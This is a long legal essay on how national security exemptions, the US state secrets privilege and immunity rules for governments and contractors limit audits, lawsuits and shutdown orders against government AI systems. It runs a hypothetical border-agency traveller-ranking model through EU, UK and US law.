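Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body uses them. The exemption can therefore cover a private contractor as well as an army. The main legal reason for it is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

The word "exclusively" makes the AI Act's exemption narrower than the American one in one respect. In the United States, a system can qualify because its use "involves" intelligence activities, even if it also does civilian work. Under Recital 24 of the AI Act, which explains how to read the exemption, a supplier that sells a system for both military and police work must comply with the Act. The Act also covers any later police or humanitarian use of an army's system, even if that use is temporary. An intelligence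 service that buys a dual-use system can still use it for national security without following the Act's rules for users.

Systems that the Act covers can also be hidden from the public. Suppliers of high-risk AI, and public authorities that use it, must generally register it in an EU database. For law enforcement, migration and border control, Article 49(4) requires less information and puts the entries in a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Reporters can't look up these systems, but regulators still have a list of what to inspect.

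The Act's duties for high-risk systems have not started. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as border control and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. As first adopted, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires countries to assess risks, provide remedies and set up effective oversight. Article 3 excludes national defence and lets governments leave out activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities still comply with international human rights law. A government that uses this option need not apply the treaty's requirements on assessment and oversight to those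 activities.

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a government policy, central departments should publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. The exemptions largely follow the Freedom of Information Act 2000, so a department can leave out details whose release would harm national security, defence or law enforcement. The standard covers only publication and doesn't require departments to give a regulator what they withhold.

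Invoking national security does not always exempt European governments from EU law. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU Court of Justice considered French rules that made telecoms companies store everyone's traffic and location data and run automated analysis on it to detect possible terrorists. France and other governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply because the rules served national security. The court ruled that this purpose alone did not put the rules outside EU law, since they regulated what private companies did with data.

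The court then set conditions on the automated analysis. A country may order it only when it faces a serious and genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable, and only for a limited time. A court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to review the decision. The criteria must be reliable and must not discriminate, and a person must re-examine each match before the authorities act against anyone. These conditions came from privacy law, but they amount to audit and shutdown requirements for an intelligence algorithm.

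Where a state intercepts data itself, without requiring companies to process anything, the court left the matter to national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. The AI Act's exemption is also broader than the one the court was interpreting, since it applies to any kind of body. The judgment therefore probably can't be used to force an intelligence service's contractor to follow the AI Act. It does make it harder for governments to relabel ordinary policing as national security, because the court described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, and treated it as distinct from fighting even serious crime.

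### One ranking, two agencies

Suppose first that the border agency runs the traveller-ranking model in the United States. The agency is civilian, but the model runs on a classified network and reads intelligence reports, so it is almost certainly a national security system, which M-25-21 does not cover. The department's directive still applies, and it bars officers from detaining a traveller's belongings solely because of how the model ranks her. If the model breaks the directive, the chief AI officer could retire it or waive the rule it broke.

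If the agency instead ran the model on an ordinary network, using only unclassified travel records, M-25-21 would probably cover it. The ranking would be high-impact because it is a principal basis for deciding whom to hold. The agency would have to list the model, test it, assess its impact and stop using it if it could not meet the safeguards. The agency's choice of network would therefore determine whether the traveller had any of these protections.

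If a military intelligence service used the same American model and passed the ranking to border officers, the system would be exempt even if every document in it were public, because it "involves intelligence activities". The inventory rules would exclude it on a second ground, because the service belongs to the intelligence community. The service's own use of the model would be governed by Pentagon policy, the general principles of NSPM-11 and, if it exists, the new government-wide policy, but not by the DHS directive.

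The border agency's model would be high-risk under the EU's AI Act, even on a classified network, because the Act lists systems that assess the security risk posed by someone entering a member state. From December 2027 the agency would have to register it in the non-public section of the EU database, assess its effect on fundamental rights, keep logs and assign trained people to oversee it. A national regulator could demand the documents and, if the agency did not fix a serious risk, restrict or prohibit the system.

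A European military intelligence service could use the model outside the Act as long as it did so only for national security, such as finding foreign spies. If border officers also used the ranking to catch smugglers, the purpose would no longer be exclusively national security, and this second use should fall under the Act. But that use could go unnoticed, because the service would not have registered the model, and officers who receive a list of names may not know that AI produced it.

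### The users and the people affected

There are good reasons for separate national-security rules. A system that intercepts missiles can't notify the people it affects or offer them an appeal, and a navy can't consult the public about how its submarines avoid detection. The laws of war already govern the use of force, and military testers know more about combat conditions than a civilian regulator. The White House also says that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", which is a serious disadvantage if an adversary is moving faster.

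The case for exempting national security systems is persuasive for weapons but much less so for systems that rank travellers. A woman held overnight because of such a ranking loses the same night whether a border agency or an intelligence service ranked her, but she is less likely to learn about the ranking if it was the intelligence service. A 2024 article in the online law journal Just Security argued on similar grounds that transparency is in some ways more necessary for national security systems, because the people they affect have so few ways to find out and seek redress. It proposed that agencies document why each AI system qualifies as a national security system, and that the Office of Management and Budget, the Pentagon or the Office of the Director of National Intelligence review the claim.

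Agencies can sort the uses of an intelligence tool by their effects even if, as a supporter of the exemption might point out, the same tool may harm both foreigners abroad and people at an airport. The 2024 framework did this within the exempt category by asking whether a use could deprive someone of liberty or entry to the country. Its repeal shows how easily a president can withdraw such rules, but the administration that replaced it has not argued that sorting uses by their effects was impossible.

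The need for secrecy does not justify having no audit rule. When a European police or immigration authority develops its own high-risk system, the AI Act lets the authority keep the technical documents on its premises. The regulator sends staff with security clearances to read them there. A similar rule for the American border agency would keep its thresholds secret from smugglers while giving someone outside the agency the right to count its mistakes.

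## How state secrets keep a case out of court

A lawsuit can produce something close to an audit even where no AI rule requires one. Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses, a stage called discovery. A traveller who sued the border agency could ask for the records of its ranking model, and her own expert could count the model's mistakes. A judge who found the ranking unlawful could order the agency to stop using it.

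The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit because disclosing it would harm national security, and courts sometimes dismiss the whole lawsuit as a result. The government doesn't claim the privilege often. Between 1953 and the first Trump administration, courts ruled on it in fewer than 100 published civil cases, according to *Update on State Secrets Litigation Under the Trump Administration*, a newsletter from the law firm Wiley. But those cases tend to involve the programmes that outsiders have the fewest other ways to examine.

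### Proving that the system was used

Some suits over secret programmes fail before anyone claims the privilege, because the plaintiff lacks standing. To have standing, she must show that the defendant has injured her or is about to, and that a court could remedy the injury. Someone who has been watched or scored by a secret system may have no way to show this.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Their work involved talking to people abroad whom the government was likely to target, and some had paid to travel to meet sources in person. The Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four because the harm they feared was not "certainly impending". They would be harmed only if the government targeted their contacts, used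 this law instead of another, won the surveillance court's approval, succeeded in intercepting communications, and picked up the plaintiffs' own conversations. The Court did not count the travel costs as harm because the plaintiffs had chosen to spend the money out of fear.

The Court also rejected the suggestion that the government could tell a judge privately whether it was listening to the plaintiffs. Justice Alito wrote that a terrorist could then find out whether he was under surveillance by suing. He added that other people could still challenge the law, because the government had to notify criminal defendants before using evidence from the surveillance against them. But the Justice Department had not been giving defendants this notice, and began to do so only later that year.

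The traveller is better placed than the plaintiffs in *Clapper*, because a night in a cell is an injury she can prove. But she would struggle to connect it to the model if the agency won't say why officers detained her. To win a court order against future use of the model, she would also have to show that the agency was likely to do the same to her again, a requirement the Supreme Court applied in a 1983 case about police chokeholds. Someone the model had ranked but officers had never stopped would probably have their case dismissed at the start.

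Even a plaintiff with good evidence of surveillance can lose because of the state secrets privilege. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued over the NSA's searches of internet traffic entering and leaving the country. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that Wikimedia had enough public evidence to take the question of standing to trial, but dismissed the case under the privilege. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in February 2023, according to AllSides' *SCOTUS Says Domestic Spying Is Too Secret To Be Challenged in Court* (2023).

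### The claim and the judge's review

The modern rules come from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Five years earlier, a B-29 bomber had caught fire and crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. Three civilian observers died, and their widows sued the government for negligence. They asked for the official accident report and the survivors' statements. The Air Force refused to show these even to the trial judge, so he ruled for the widows on negligence. The Supreme Court overturned his ruling without reading the report.

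To start the procedure, the head of the department that controls the information must consider the matter personally and then make a formal written claim, according to *The State Secrets Privilege*, a Congressional Research Service report (Elsea and Liu, 2022). Only the government can claim or waive the privilege. The border agency's supplier couldn't claim it to hide an embarrassing test result or waive it to clear its own name. The government can make the claim at any stage, even before anyone has asked for a document. It can also intervene in a suit between private parties. It did so in a $69 million case against the contractor AECOM and asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Crowell & Moring's *Government Assertion of State Secrets Privilege in Private Party Litigation* (2017).

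The judge must then decide whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose matters that should stay secret for national security. The government has to persuade her, and the more the plaintiff needs the evidence, the more closely she examines the claim. She may read the documents in private if the need is great, but the government's written claim may be enough if the plaintiff could prove the case another way. In *Reynolds* the Air Force had offered to let the surviving crew testify, so the Supreme Court saw little reason to look further.

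The plaintiff's need for the evidence affects only how closely the judge examines the government's claim of privilege. If the judge accepts that claim, the evidence stays out of the case no matter how much the plaintiff needs it.

Finally, the court excludes the secret evidence from the case. Judges try to separate secret material from the rest, for instance by blacking out parts of a document. Judges who worry that pieces of information that are harmless on their own could together reveal a secret tend to defer more to the agency.

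Decades later, the daughter of one of the men killed in the B-29 found the declassified accident report online. It contained nothing of substance about the secret equipment, but it showed that the Air Force had not made modifications meant to remove a fire hazard in the engines. The families went back to court and argued that the government had defrauded the Supreme Court in 1953. They lost, partly because a judge thought the report might reasonably have revealed something about Air Force engineering at the time. Even if the judge was right, the privilege kept evidence of negligence from the families in the case that established it.

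### When the evidence is gone

With most legal privileges, such as the one protecting conversations with a lawyer, the trial goes on without the privileged evidence. The Supreme Court ordered this in *Reynolds*, and the widows eventually settled. Courts have since gone further and dismissed cases on three grounds. Goitein, who directs the national security programme at the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, sets them out in *The State Secrets Sidestep*.

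A court may dismiss a case if the plaintiff can't prove the basic elements of her claim without the secret evidence, or if the government can't defend itself without it. The broadest ground for dismissal is that the secrets are so central to the case, or so hard to separate from the public facts, that any trial would risk revealing them. The traveller's case could be dismissed on any of these grounds. She might have no proof that a model ranked her, the agency might need intelligence reports to show that it had good reason to detain her, or every witness might know too much to testify without risking the release of secrets.

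Goitein accepts only the first of these grounds as a normal consequence of losing evidence, and only after discovery has shown what evidence exists. A judge who dismisses a case earlier is relying on the government's prediction of what the evidence will be. Goitein calls the second ground a "heads-we-win, tails-you-lose" rule, because the missing evidence always hurts the plaintiff, even though the government chose to withhold it.

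The government has a serious argument on the second ground, because it may have acted lawfully and be unable to say so. In a 1984 case, *Molerio v. FBI*, the judges read a secret affidavit and accepted that the FBI had rejected a job applicant for a reason unrelated to his father's political speech. They thought that letting a jury hear the opposite would make a "mockery of justice". The case supports dismissal when a judge has read the secret defence and found it convincing, but it gives weaker support when nobody outside the government has tested the defence. Some courts have required the defence to be valid, and at least one refused to dismiss a No Fly List suit despite a state secrets claim, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss State Secrets Case* records.

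### Agreements that nobody can enforce

A separate and older rule ends some cases without any review of evidence. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the estate of a Union spy sued for money that it said President Lincoln had promised him for secret work in the Civil War. The Supreme Court dismissed the claim because the agreement required both sides to keep it secret, and a suit would itself be a breach. In 2005 the Court applied the same rule, now called the *Totten* bar, to a suit by two people who said they had spied for the CIA in the Cold War.

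The Supreme Court once applied the bar to something like an audit. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), campaigners sued to make the Navy prepare and publish an environmental impact statement for a storage site that they believed would hold nuclear weapons. The Navy had to publish a statement only if it planned to store such weapons there, and it could neither confirm nor deny that it did. The Court held that judges could not examine the matter, although the Navy might still have to write a statement for its own use. Courts could likewise refuse to examine a suit seeking the impact assessment of an unacknowledged AI system. Goitein notes that scholars treat *Weinberger* as an anomaly, because most *Totten* cases concern secret contracts. The government cites it as proof that the bar extends beyond such contracts.

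State secrets can also keep courts from ruling on a contractor's defence. In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to build the A-12, a stealth aircraft. The work fell behind, and in 1991 the Navy cancelled the contract for default and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion. The companies replied that the Navy had caused the delays by withholding what it knew about stealth technology. No court could test this defence without exposing military secrets.

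In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously left both sides "where they stood when they knocked on the courthouse door". The companies kept the money the Navy had already paid them, and the Navy did not have to pay them more. The Court reasoned that both sides must have accepted this risk when they signed a contract for secret work. They settled in 2014.

Suppose the border agency cancels its contract because the model keeps confusing similar names, and demands a refund. The supplier says the agency gave it corrupted records. If a court could not test that defence without exposing secrets, the money would stay with whoever held it. Regardless of who was at fault, an agency that had paid in advance would lose, as would a supplier still waiting to be paid, so both have a reason to negotiate hard over the payment schedule. Neither could use the lawsuit to establish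 why the model failed, which is what a traveller would most like to know. The rule applies only where the defence is plausible and depends on secrets, so a dispute over an unpaid invoice could still go ahead if no such defence were raised.

### Zubaydah and Fazaga

The government claimed the state secrets privilege more often after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It also began to argue that the subject of a case could be a state secret even when no contract was involved. The Bush administration argued this in suits over the CIA's transfer of prisoners to countries that tortured them, and in suits over surveillance, including one against AT&T before Congress gave telephone companies immunity. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder introduced a stricter internal standard and several layers of approval for claiming the privilege. Goitein reports that the Justice Department then reviewed its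 pending cases and kept making the earlier arguments in all of them.

In 2022 the Supreme Court decided two state secrets cases in the same week. One, *United States v. Zubaydah*, concerned a prisoner whom the CIA had tortured in the mistaken belief that he was a senior member of al-Qaeda. He wanted to question two contractors who had designed the interrogation methods and use their testimony in a criminal investigation in Poland. The government claimed the privilege over anything that would confirm or deny that the CIA had held prisoners in Poland, although the European Court of Human Rights had already found that it did. The Court upheld the claim and ordered the case dismissed. It held that the privilege can cover a public fact if the government has never officially confirmed it, and that the contractors' testimony would amount to confirmation by the CIA.

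Under that reasoning, even if newspapers described the border agency's model in detail, a court might refuse to let the AI supplier's engineers testify that the description was accurate.

Critics disagree about how much damage *Zubaydah* did. Murphy, in *The Chamber of Secrets*, argues that courts now accept the government's claim without examining it further and usually dismiss the case. Goitein also thinks the Court deferred too much, but she expects the dismissal to have little effect elsewhere because it depended on an unusual statute for collecting evidence to use in foreign proceedings. Her reading fits later events better, since lower courts have kept examining claims closely.

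*FBI v. Fazaga*, the other 2022 case, began in 2011, when three Muslim men in Southern California sued, alleging that the FBI had paid an informant, Craig Monteilh, to spy on people in mosques solely because of their religion. The FBI replied that the operation had focused on fewer than 25 people and had proper grounds. The attorney general claimed the state secrets privilege over who the targets were, why the FBI had chosen them, and how it had watched them. The trial judge dismissed most of the case in 2012, acknowledging that the privilege might mean "the sacrifice of individual liberties for the sake of national security", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Court Dismisses Case Based on State Secrets Privilege*.

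The Ninth Circuit appeals court revived the suit. A surveillance statute lets judges privately examine secret material to decide whether surveillance was lawful, and the court held that this procedure replaced the privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, but it did not decide whether the statute applied to such a suit, or when a defence based on secrets justifies dismissal.

In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit revived the suit again. It held that a court could dismiss the suit because of a secret defence only if the evidence showed that the defence was valid, and that a judge could read the evidence in private to find out. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the Department of Justice argued that the privilege exists to remove secret evidence from a case, so a judge who uses that evidence to decide the merits defeats that purpose.

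The Supreme Court never resolved that dispute, and after 15 years no court has decided whether the FBI chose its targets by religion. In 2025 Monteilh withdrew his allegations in a series of letters, and he now says he organised the lawsuit as revenge, according to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026). The plaintiffs point out that the letters are unsworn and see no reason to believe them. On 6 April 2026 the Court set aside the Ninth Circuit's decision and sent the case back to the trial court to reconsider in light of "recent factual developments", according to the Supreme Court's official docket, *No. 25-430*.

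The privilege can also make a court order harder to enforce. In March 2025 Judge James Boasberg asked for details of the flights that had carried Venezuelan migrants to a prison in El Salvador, to find out whether officials had disobeyed his order to stop the removals. The government claimed the privilege over those details. A judge who ordered an agency to switch off a classified AI model could face the same response if she asked for the logs to check that the agency had complied.

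### The nearest thing to an AI case

No court appears to have ruled on a claim of the privilege over an AI model. The closest case may be a company's suit accusing the government of infringing its patent and copyright in technology for geospatial intelligence, which is drawn from images and location data. From 2021, the government claimed the privilege over subjects that included what the software did. According to Morgan Lewis' *From Critical Materials to Bid Protests, Contractors Face New Supply Chain* (2026), the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the United States, tried for several years to save the case by excluding the secrets. It dismissed the case in the summer of 2026 after concluding that the government could not defend itself properly and that a trial would risk disclosure.

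*Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* (Lidgett, 2026) seems to describe the same case, which it says was about "object-based identification software". The facts also match *Geospatial Technology Associates v. United States*, filed in March 2016. In May 2024 a judge in that case refused to throw out the company's claims because they raised issues that "must be addressed at trial" (Crowell & Moring, *Contractor's Copyright Infringement Claims Raise Issues That "Must be Addressed at Trial"*, 2024). Software that identifies objects in images may well use AI, but neither account of the dismissal says this software did.

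Courts can still decide some disputes over military AI despite secrecy. Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* describes a California court's ruling for Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. The court could consider social media posts by the president and the defence secretary, along with an account of the negotiations. It could therefore judge how officials had treated the company without asking what the model did on a classified network. The traveller's case would depend on what a model did on such a network.

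### Letting someone else see the evidence

England once had a stricter rule than the American one. Until the House of Lords changed the law in 1968, judges could not question a minister's claim that a document had to stay secret. They now can, and the Justice and Security Act 2013 gave British civil courts another option, the closed material procedure.

A judge can allow a closed hearing if a party would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security, and if closing the hearing is in the interests of the fair and effective administration of justice. The government then shows the secret evidence to the judge and to a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who represents the interests of the person excluded from the hearing. The advocate can argue that some of the evidence should be public and can challenge the rest in the closed hearing. After reading the evidence,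 however, the advocate can't discuss the case with that person unless the court permits it. The judge may give one judgment in public and another in secret.

In a British court, the traveller would have a better chance of a ruling on whether the agency had wronged her. She might not learn why she won or lost, and the government could defeat her with evidence she never saw. Special advocates have called the system unfair for that reason. They have also complained that in practice they can't call expert witnesses, which would be a serious weakness in a case about a model's error rate.

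The American government objects even to a private hearing before a judge. The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* accepts that judges read classified documents in other kinds of cases, but distinguishes those cases from suits like *Fazaga*. In a records case, the judge decides only whether an agency classified a document properly. In a criminal case, prosecutors can drop the charges if a trial would reveal too much, but the government can't withdraw a lawsuit someone else brought.

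That last point is true, but the government could settle, or concede the fact it doesn't want to discuss. Between 2008 and 2016, members of Congress introduced several bills, most of them called the State Secrets Protection Act, that would have pushed the government towards such choices. The Senate version would have required judges to look at the evidence itself and limited dismissals before discovery. Where possible, the government would have had to provide an unclassified substitute, such as a summary or an admission of the relevant facts. If it refused a court's order to do so in a suit against it, the judge would have decided the disputed point in the plaintiff's favour. None became law.

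Michael Mukasey, then attorney general, opposed the 2008 bill, arguing that it would give judges decisions that the Constitution leaves to the president. Goitein replies that Congress shares control of national security information and has legislated on it many times, for example on nuclear secrets. Her argument is stronger, since the Supreme Court has never held that Congress cannot regulate the privilege. The practical objections are harder to dismiss. A judge may not recognise which detail would help an enemy, each additional reader increases the risk of a leak, and a rule that penalises the government for withholding evidence could make it pay for wrongs it did not commit.

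These risks vary with the evidence. In *Fazaga* the plaintiffs' main claim depended on whom the FBI was investigating and why, and a suspect might have learned even from a summary that he was being investigated. The border agency could more safely disclose how often its model raised false alarms. That figure would be a useful substitute only if someone had checked it against the secret logs, which few judges could do alone. American judges can appoint neutral experts, but those experts would still need clearance from the executive branch.

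## Who is immune from lawsuits over a government AI system

A traveller who overcomes the state secrets privilege and proves that the border agency's model confused her with someone else can still lose because the defendant is immune. Federal law protects the government, its officers and some of its suppliers from many claims for money, but it gives the government far less protection from a court order to stop. She may therefore have a better chance of making the agency switch off the model than of being compensated for her night in a cell.

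### Orders to stop

In 1976 Congress amended the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which people challenge federal agencies in court, to waive sovereign immunity for most suits that do not ask for money. Under section 702 of title 5, a court cannot dismiss a suit "seeking relief other than money damages" just because the defendant is the United States. An order, such as one telling an agency to switch off a model, must specify the officials responsible for compliance.

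The U.S. Department of Justice's *Effect of Declaratory Judgment Act and Administrative Procedure Act* calls this waiver partial. Section 701 of the Administrative Procedure Act excludes "military authority exercised in the field in time of war or in occupied territory", so nobody could use the Act to stop an army from choosing targets with AI during a battle. But according to an older article, *The Administrative Procedure Act and the Military Departments*, courts apply the Act to the military departments except for such named functions. A Pentagon office that screened job applicants with AI in peacetime could not rely on the exclusion.

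Section 701 also excludes decisions that another statute bars courts from reviewing, and decisions that the law commits to an agency's discretion. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the CIA director's decisions to dismiss employees fell in the second group, but it let a dismissed employee argue that the agency had violated the Constitution.

Unless another statute provides for review, a person suing under the Administrative Procedure Act must challenge a final agency action. An agency may argue that an AI score is only advice and that the officer's decision is the final action. In 1990 the Supreme Court refused to let environmentalists challenge a whole programme of land decisions. Someone who wants to stop a model would do better to challenge a particular decision, such as the decision to start using it, than the agency's general reliance on AI.

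A judge who has the power to order a shutdown may still decline to use it. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), the Supreme Court considered a trial judge's order restricting the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, in waters with at least 37 species of marine mammals. Environmental groups had argued that the sonar injured whales and that the Navy should first have written an environmental impact statement. The order required ships to shut down the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, eleven times the distance the Navy had set for itself, and to reduce its power in certain sea conditions.

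The Supreme Court threw out both requirements. It held that a plaintiff who wants an order before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible, and that the judge must weigh this harm against the harm the order would do to the defendant and the public. Judges must also defer to officers' professional judgment about the importance of a military interest. Senior officers had declared that they could not train crews realistically under the restrictions. The Court added that military interests do not always prevail, and the Navy had not challenged four of the judge's other restrictions.

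The Court also pointed out that the groups' legal claim was only that the Navy had to write an impact statement. A judge could order the statement and let the training continue. By the same reasoning, a judge who found that an agency had skipped a required assessment of its AI might order the assessment but leave the model running.

Commentators disagree about how far the ruling goes. A critical law-journal article, *Winter v. National Resources Defense Council*, objects to the Court's "complete deference" to the Navy's account of the facts. *No Whale of a Tale* (Reynolds, Kiekow and Smith, 2009) calls the decision "hardly revolutionary" and tied to unusual circumstances. Reynolds worked for the council, which lost the case, so he had a reason to read the ruling narrowly. The narrow reading is closer to what the Court wrote, but the critics may be right about the practical effect. A plaintiff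 who can't see how well a model works can hardly rebut an official's warning about what would happen without it.

A court order against an AI system may also help only the person who sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. An agency might be able to comply by removing only the plaintiff's name from its list. The Court left open whether judges can still set aside an unlawful agency decision for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, which would come much closer to shutting the system down.

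### Money from the government

Anyone who wants compensation needs a different waiver. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for many injuries its employees cause through negligence or other wrongful acts, roughly as they could sue a private employer under state law. Two of its exceptions matter most for AI.

The discretionary-function exception protects choices that involve policy. Judges ask whether a binding rule specified what the employee had to do. If not, they ask whether the choice was the kind that involves weighing public goals against each other, such as safety against cost. The exception applies even if the employee chose badly. Choosing a model, deciding how much testing to pay for and setting the score that triggers action would probably all qualify. Skipping a test that a binding rule required would not, because the employee had no choice to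 make.

National-security exemptions from AI rules can therefore also increase the government's immunity, because officials have more discretion when fewer binding rules apply to a system.

The combatant-activities exception bars claims arising from combat in wartime. It would probably protect the government if an AI system led soldiers to fire on the wrong building.

### Money from an official

Congress has never passed a general statute that lets people sue federal officers for violating the Constitution. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed such a suit anyway, against narcotics agents who had searched a man's home without a warrant. The Court had allowed two more kinds of suit by 1980 and has refused to add any since.

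Robert Boule, the plaintiff in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), ran the Smuggler's Inn, next to the Canadian border in Washington State, and was a paid informant for the immigration authorities. According to Sotomayor's partial dissent, border agent Erik Egbert followed a guest's car up the drive, refused to leave and threw Boule to the ground. After Boule complained, Egbert asked the tax authority and other agencies to investigate him. None found that Boule had done anything wrong.

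Boule lost. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that creating a right to sue is "a job for Congress, not the courts" in all but the most unusual circumstances, as quoted in Willamette Law Online's *Egbert v. Boule* (2022). The majority also cited the risk of undermining border security and the availability of another remedy, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Egbert v. Boule*. That remedy was a complaint to Egbert's own agency, which had to investigate it. Sotomayor did not accept this as a substitute for a lawsuit. The agency had found that Egbert showed a "lack of integrity", but its finding gave Boule no compensation, and his claims under the Federal Tort Claims Act had also failed.

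The Court did not overrule *Bivens*, but David Gans of the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group that supported Boule, said the new standard made it "incredibly difficult" to hold federal officers accountable. Even a claim that met that standard would face qualified immunity, which protects officials unless earlier law made it clear that their conduct was illegal. State officials are easier to sue because an 1871 statute allows constitutional claims against them. People falsely accused of fraud through Michigan's unemployment software have sued under that statute.

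### The supplier's defences

A company does not gain the government's immunity by working for the government. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed this on 25 February 2026 in *GEO Group v. Menocal*. GEO runs a private immigration detention centre in Colorado. Alejandro Menocal, a former detainee, alleged that the company made detainees clean the common areas without pay, under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and paid them $1 a day for other work, such as cooking.

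GEO relied on *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). The contractor had built dikes in the Missouri River on the government's instructions, and the dikes caused erosion that washed away about 95 acres of farmland. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for work done for the government if the government had the legal power to authorise the work and the contractor stayed within its instructions. The trial judge found that the government had not instructed GEO in its contract to adopt the work rules, and GEO tried to appeal at once.

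The Supreme Court ruled that GEO had to wait until after the trial to appeal. An immunity is a right not to stand trial, so a court must settle it early. *Yearsley* only gives a contractor a way to show that it acted lawfully, which makes it an ordinary defence. An AI supplier that loses a *Yearsley* argument before trial therefore can't pause the case to appeal that ruling, and the plaintiff can question its engineers in court. Reaching trial can still take a very long time. Menocal sued soon after his detention in 2014, and twelve years later his case had not gone to trial.

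A second defence, the government contractor defense, covers the design of equipment. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter copilot sued its manufacturer. He had survived a crash into the sea but drowned, and his father argued that the escape hatch was useless under water because it opened outwards against the pressure. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if:

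- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them; and
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that choosing a design is a discretionary function. If juries could punish the manufacturer for the government's choice, the manufacturer would either refuse to build the design or charge more for it.

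For years, some appeals courts gave contractors in war zones much broader protection, until *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) ended it. In 2016, Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative employed by a Fluor subcontractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, built a bomb on the base that killed five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. Army investigators mainly blamed Fluor, which had let Nayeb check out tools he didn't need and walk around without an escort. An appeals court nevertheless dismissed Hencely's suit because Fluor was taking part in combatant activities under military command.

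On 22 April 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3. The combatant-activities exception protects the government, not contractors, and *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government told it to do the very thing that caused the harm. Justice Alito objected that Fluor would blame the military for hiring Nayeb, demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders about wartime decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) notes that the ruling also supersedes decisions of two other appeals courts.

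A supplier currently has a defence if it did what the government validly told it to do. If it made its own choices or disobeyed, it generally has no defence, even in a war zone, unless Congress has passed a statute to protect it. Contractors will need to show a "close link" between their conduct and a specific federal policy, according to a comment in Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*.

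### Specifications for a model nobody specified

A general-purpose language model fits the first part of the *Boyle* test badly. The Supreme Court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters "by model number". The government has no significant interest in which way their hatches open, because it never chose that feature. The Court's other example was a contract that states an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not how to build it. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety features the contract does not mention.

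An agency that licenses a commercial language model is buying a stock product. If the contract also requires 95% accuracy, that is like specifying an air conditioner's cooling capacity, because it sets the result and leaves the method to the supplier. The supplier also can't claim that it wrote precise specifications for the government to approve, since training produces much of a model's behaviour without anyone specifying it.

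The argument changes if the agency shapes the model, for example by supplying the training records, dictating the instructions, or telling the company to remove a safeguard. If the agency ordered the company to treat similar names as matches to avoid missing anyone, a lawsuit over mistaken matches would challenge the government's own choice. The defence could therefore cover some features of a system but not others.

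In *Lewis v. Babcock Industries* (1993), an appeals court held that the government can also approve a specification later, by reordering a product it knows is defective. If that reasoning applies to software, an agency that tested a model, found errors and renewed the licence anyway would strengthen the supplier's defence. An audit that officials ignored could then make it harder for people harmed by those errors to win compensation from the supplier.

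The duty to warn gives suppliers a reason to disclose dangers, but only those they know about. A company that never checks how its model handles foreign names therefore has nothing to disclose on that point. No court appears to have applied the *Boyle* test to a language model yet.

### Immunity after the fact

Congress can also end a pending lawsuit. In December 2005 the New York Times revealed that President Bush had let the NSA intercept some international calls and emails without warrants. The next month the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued AT&T for helping the NSA. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, described equipment that copied internet traffic and sent it to a secret room in an AT&T building in San Francisco. Customers also sued Verizon and other companies, and dozens of cases went to the same judge, Vaughn Walker. One of the statutes they sued under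 set minimum damages of $1,000 a person, so a company with millions of customers could have owed billions of dollars.

The government claimed the state secrets privilege, but in July 2006 Walker refused to dismiss the AT&T case because so much was already public. While that ruling was on appeal, the Bush administration asked Congress to protect the companies. Supporters argued that the companies had relied in good faith on written assurances, could not defend themselves without revealing secrets, and might refuse to help in the next emergency. Opponents replied that the law already protected a company that had a court order or a proper certification, and that the lawsuits were the best chance of finding out whether the programme was legal.

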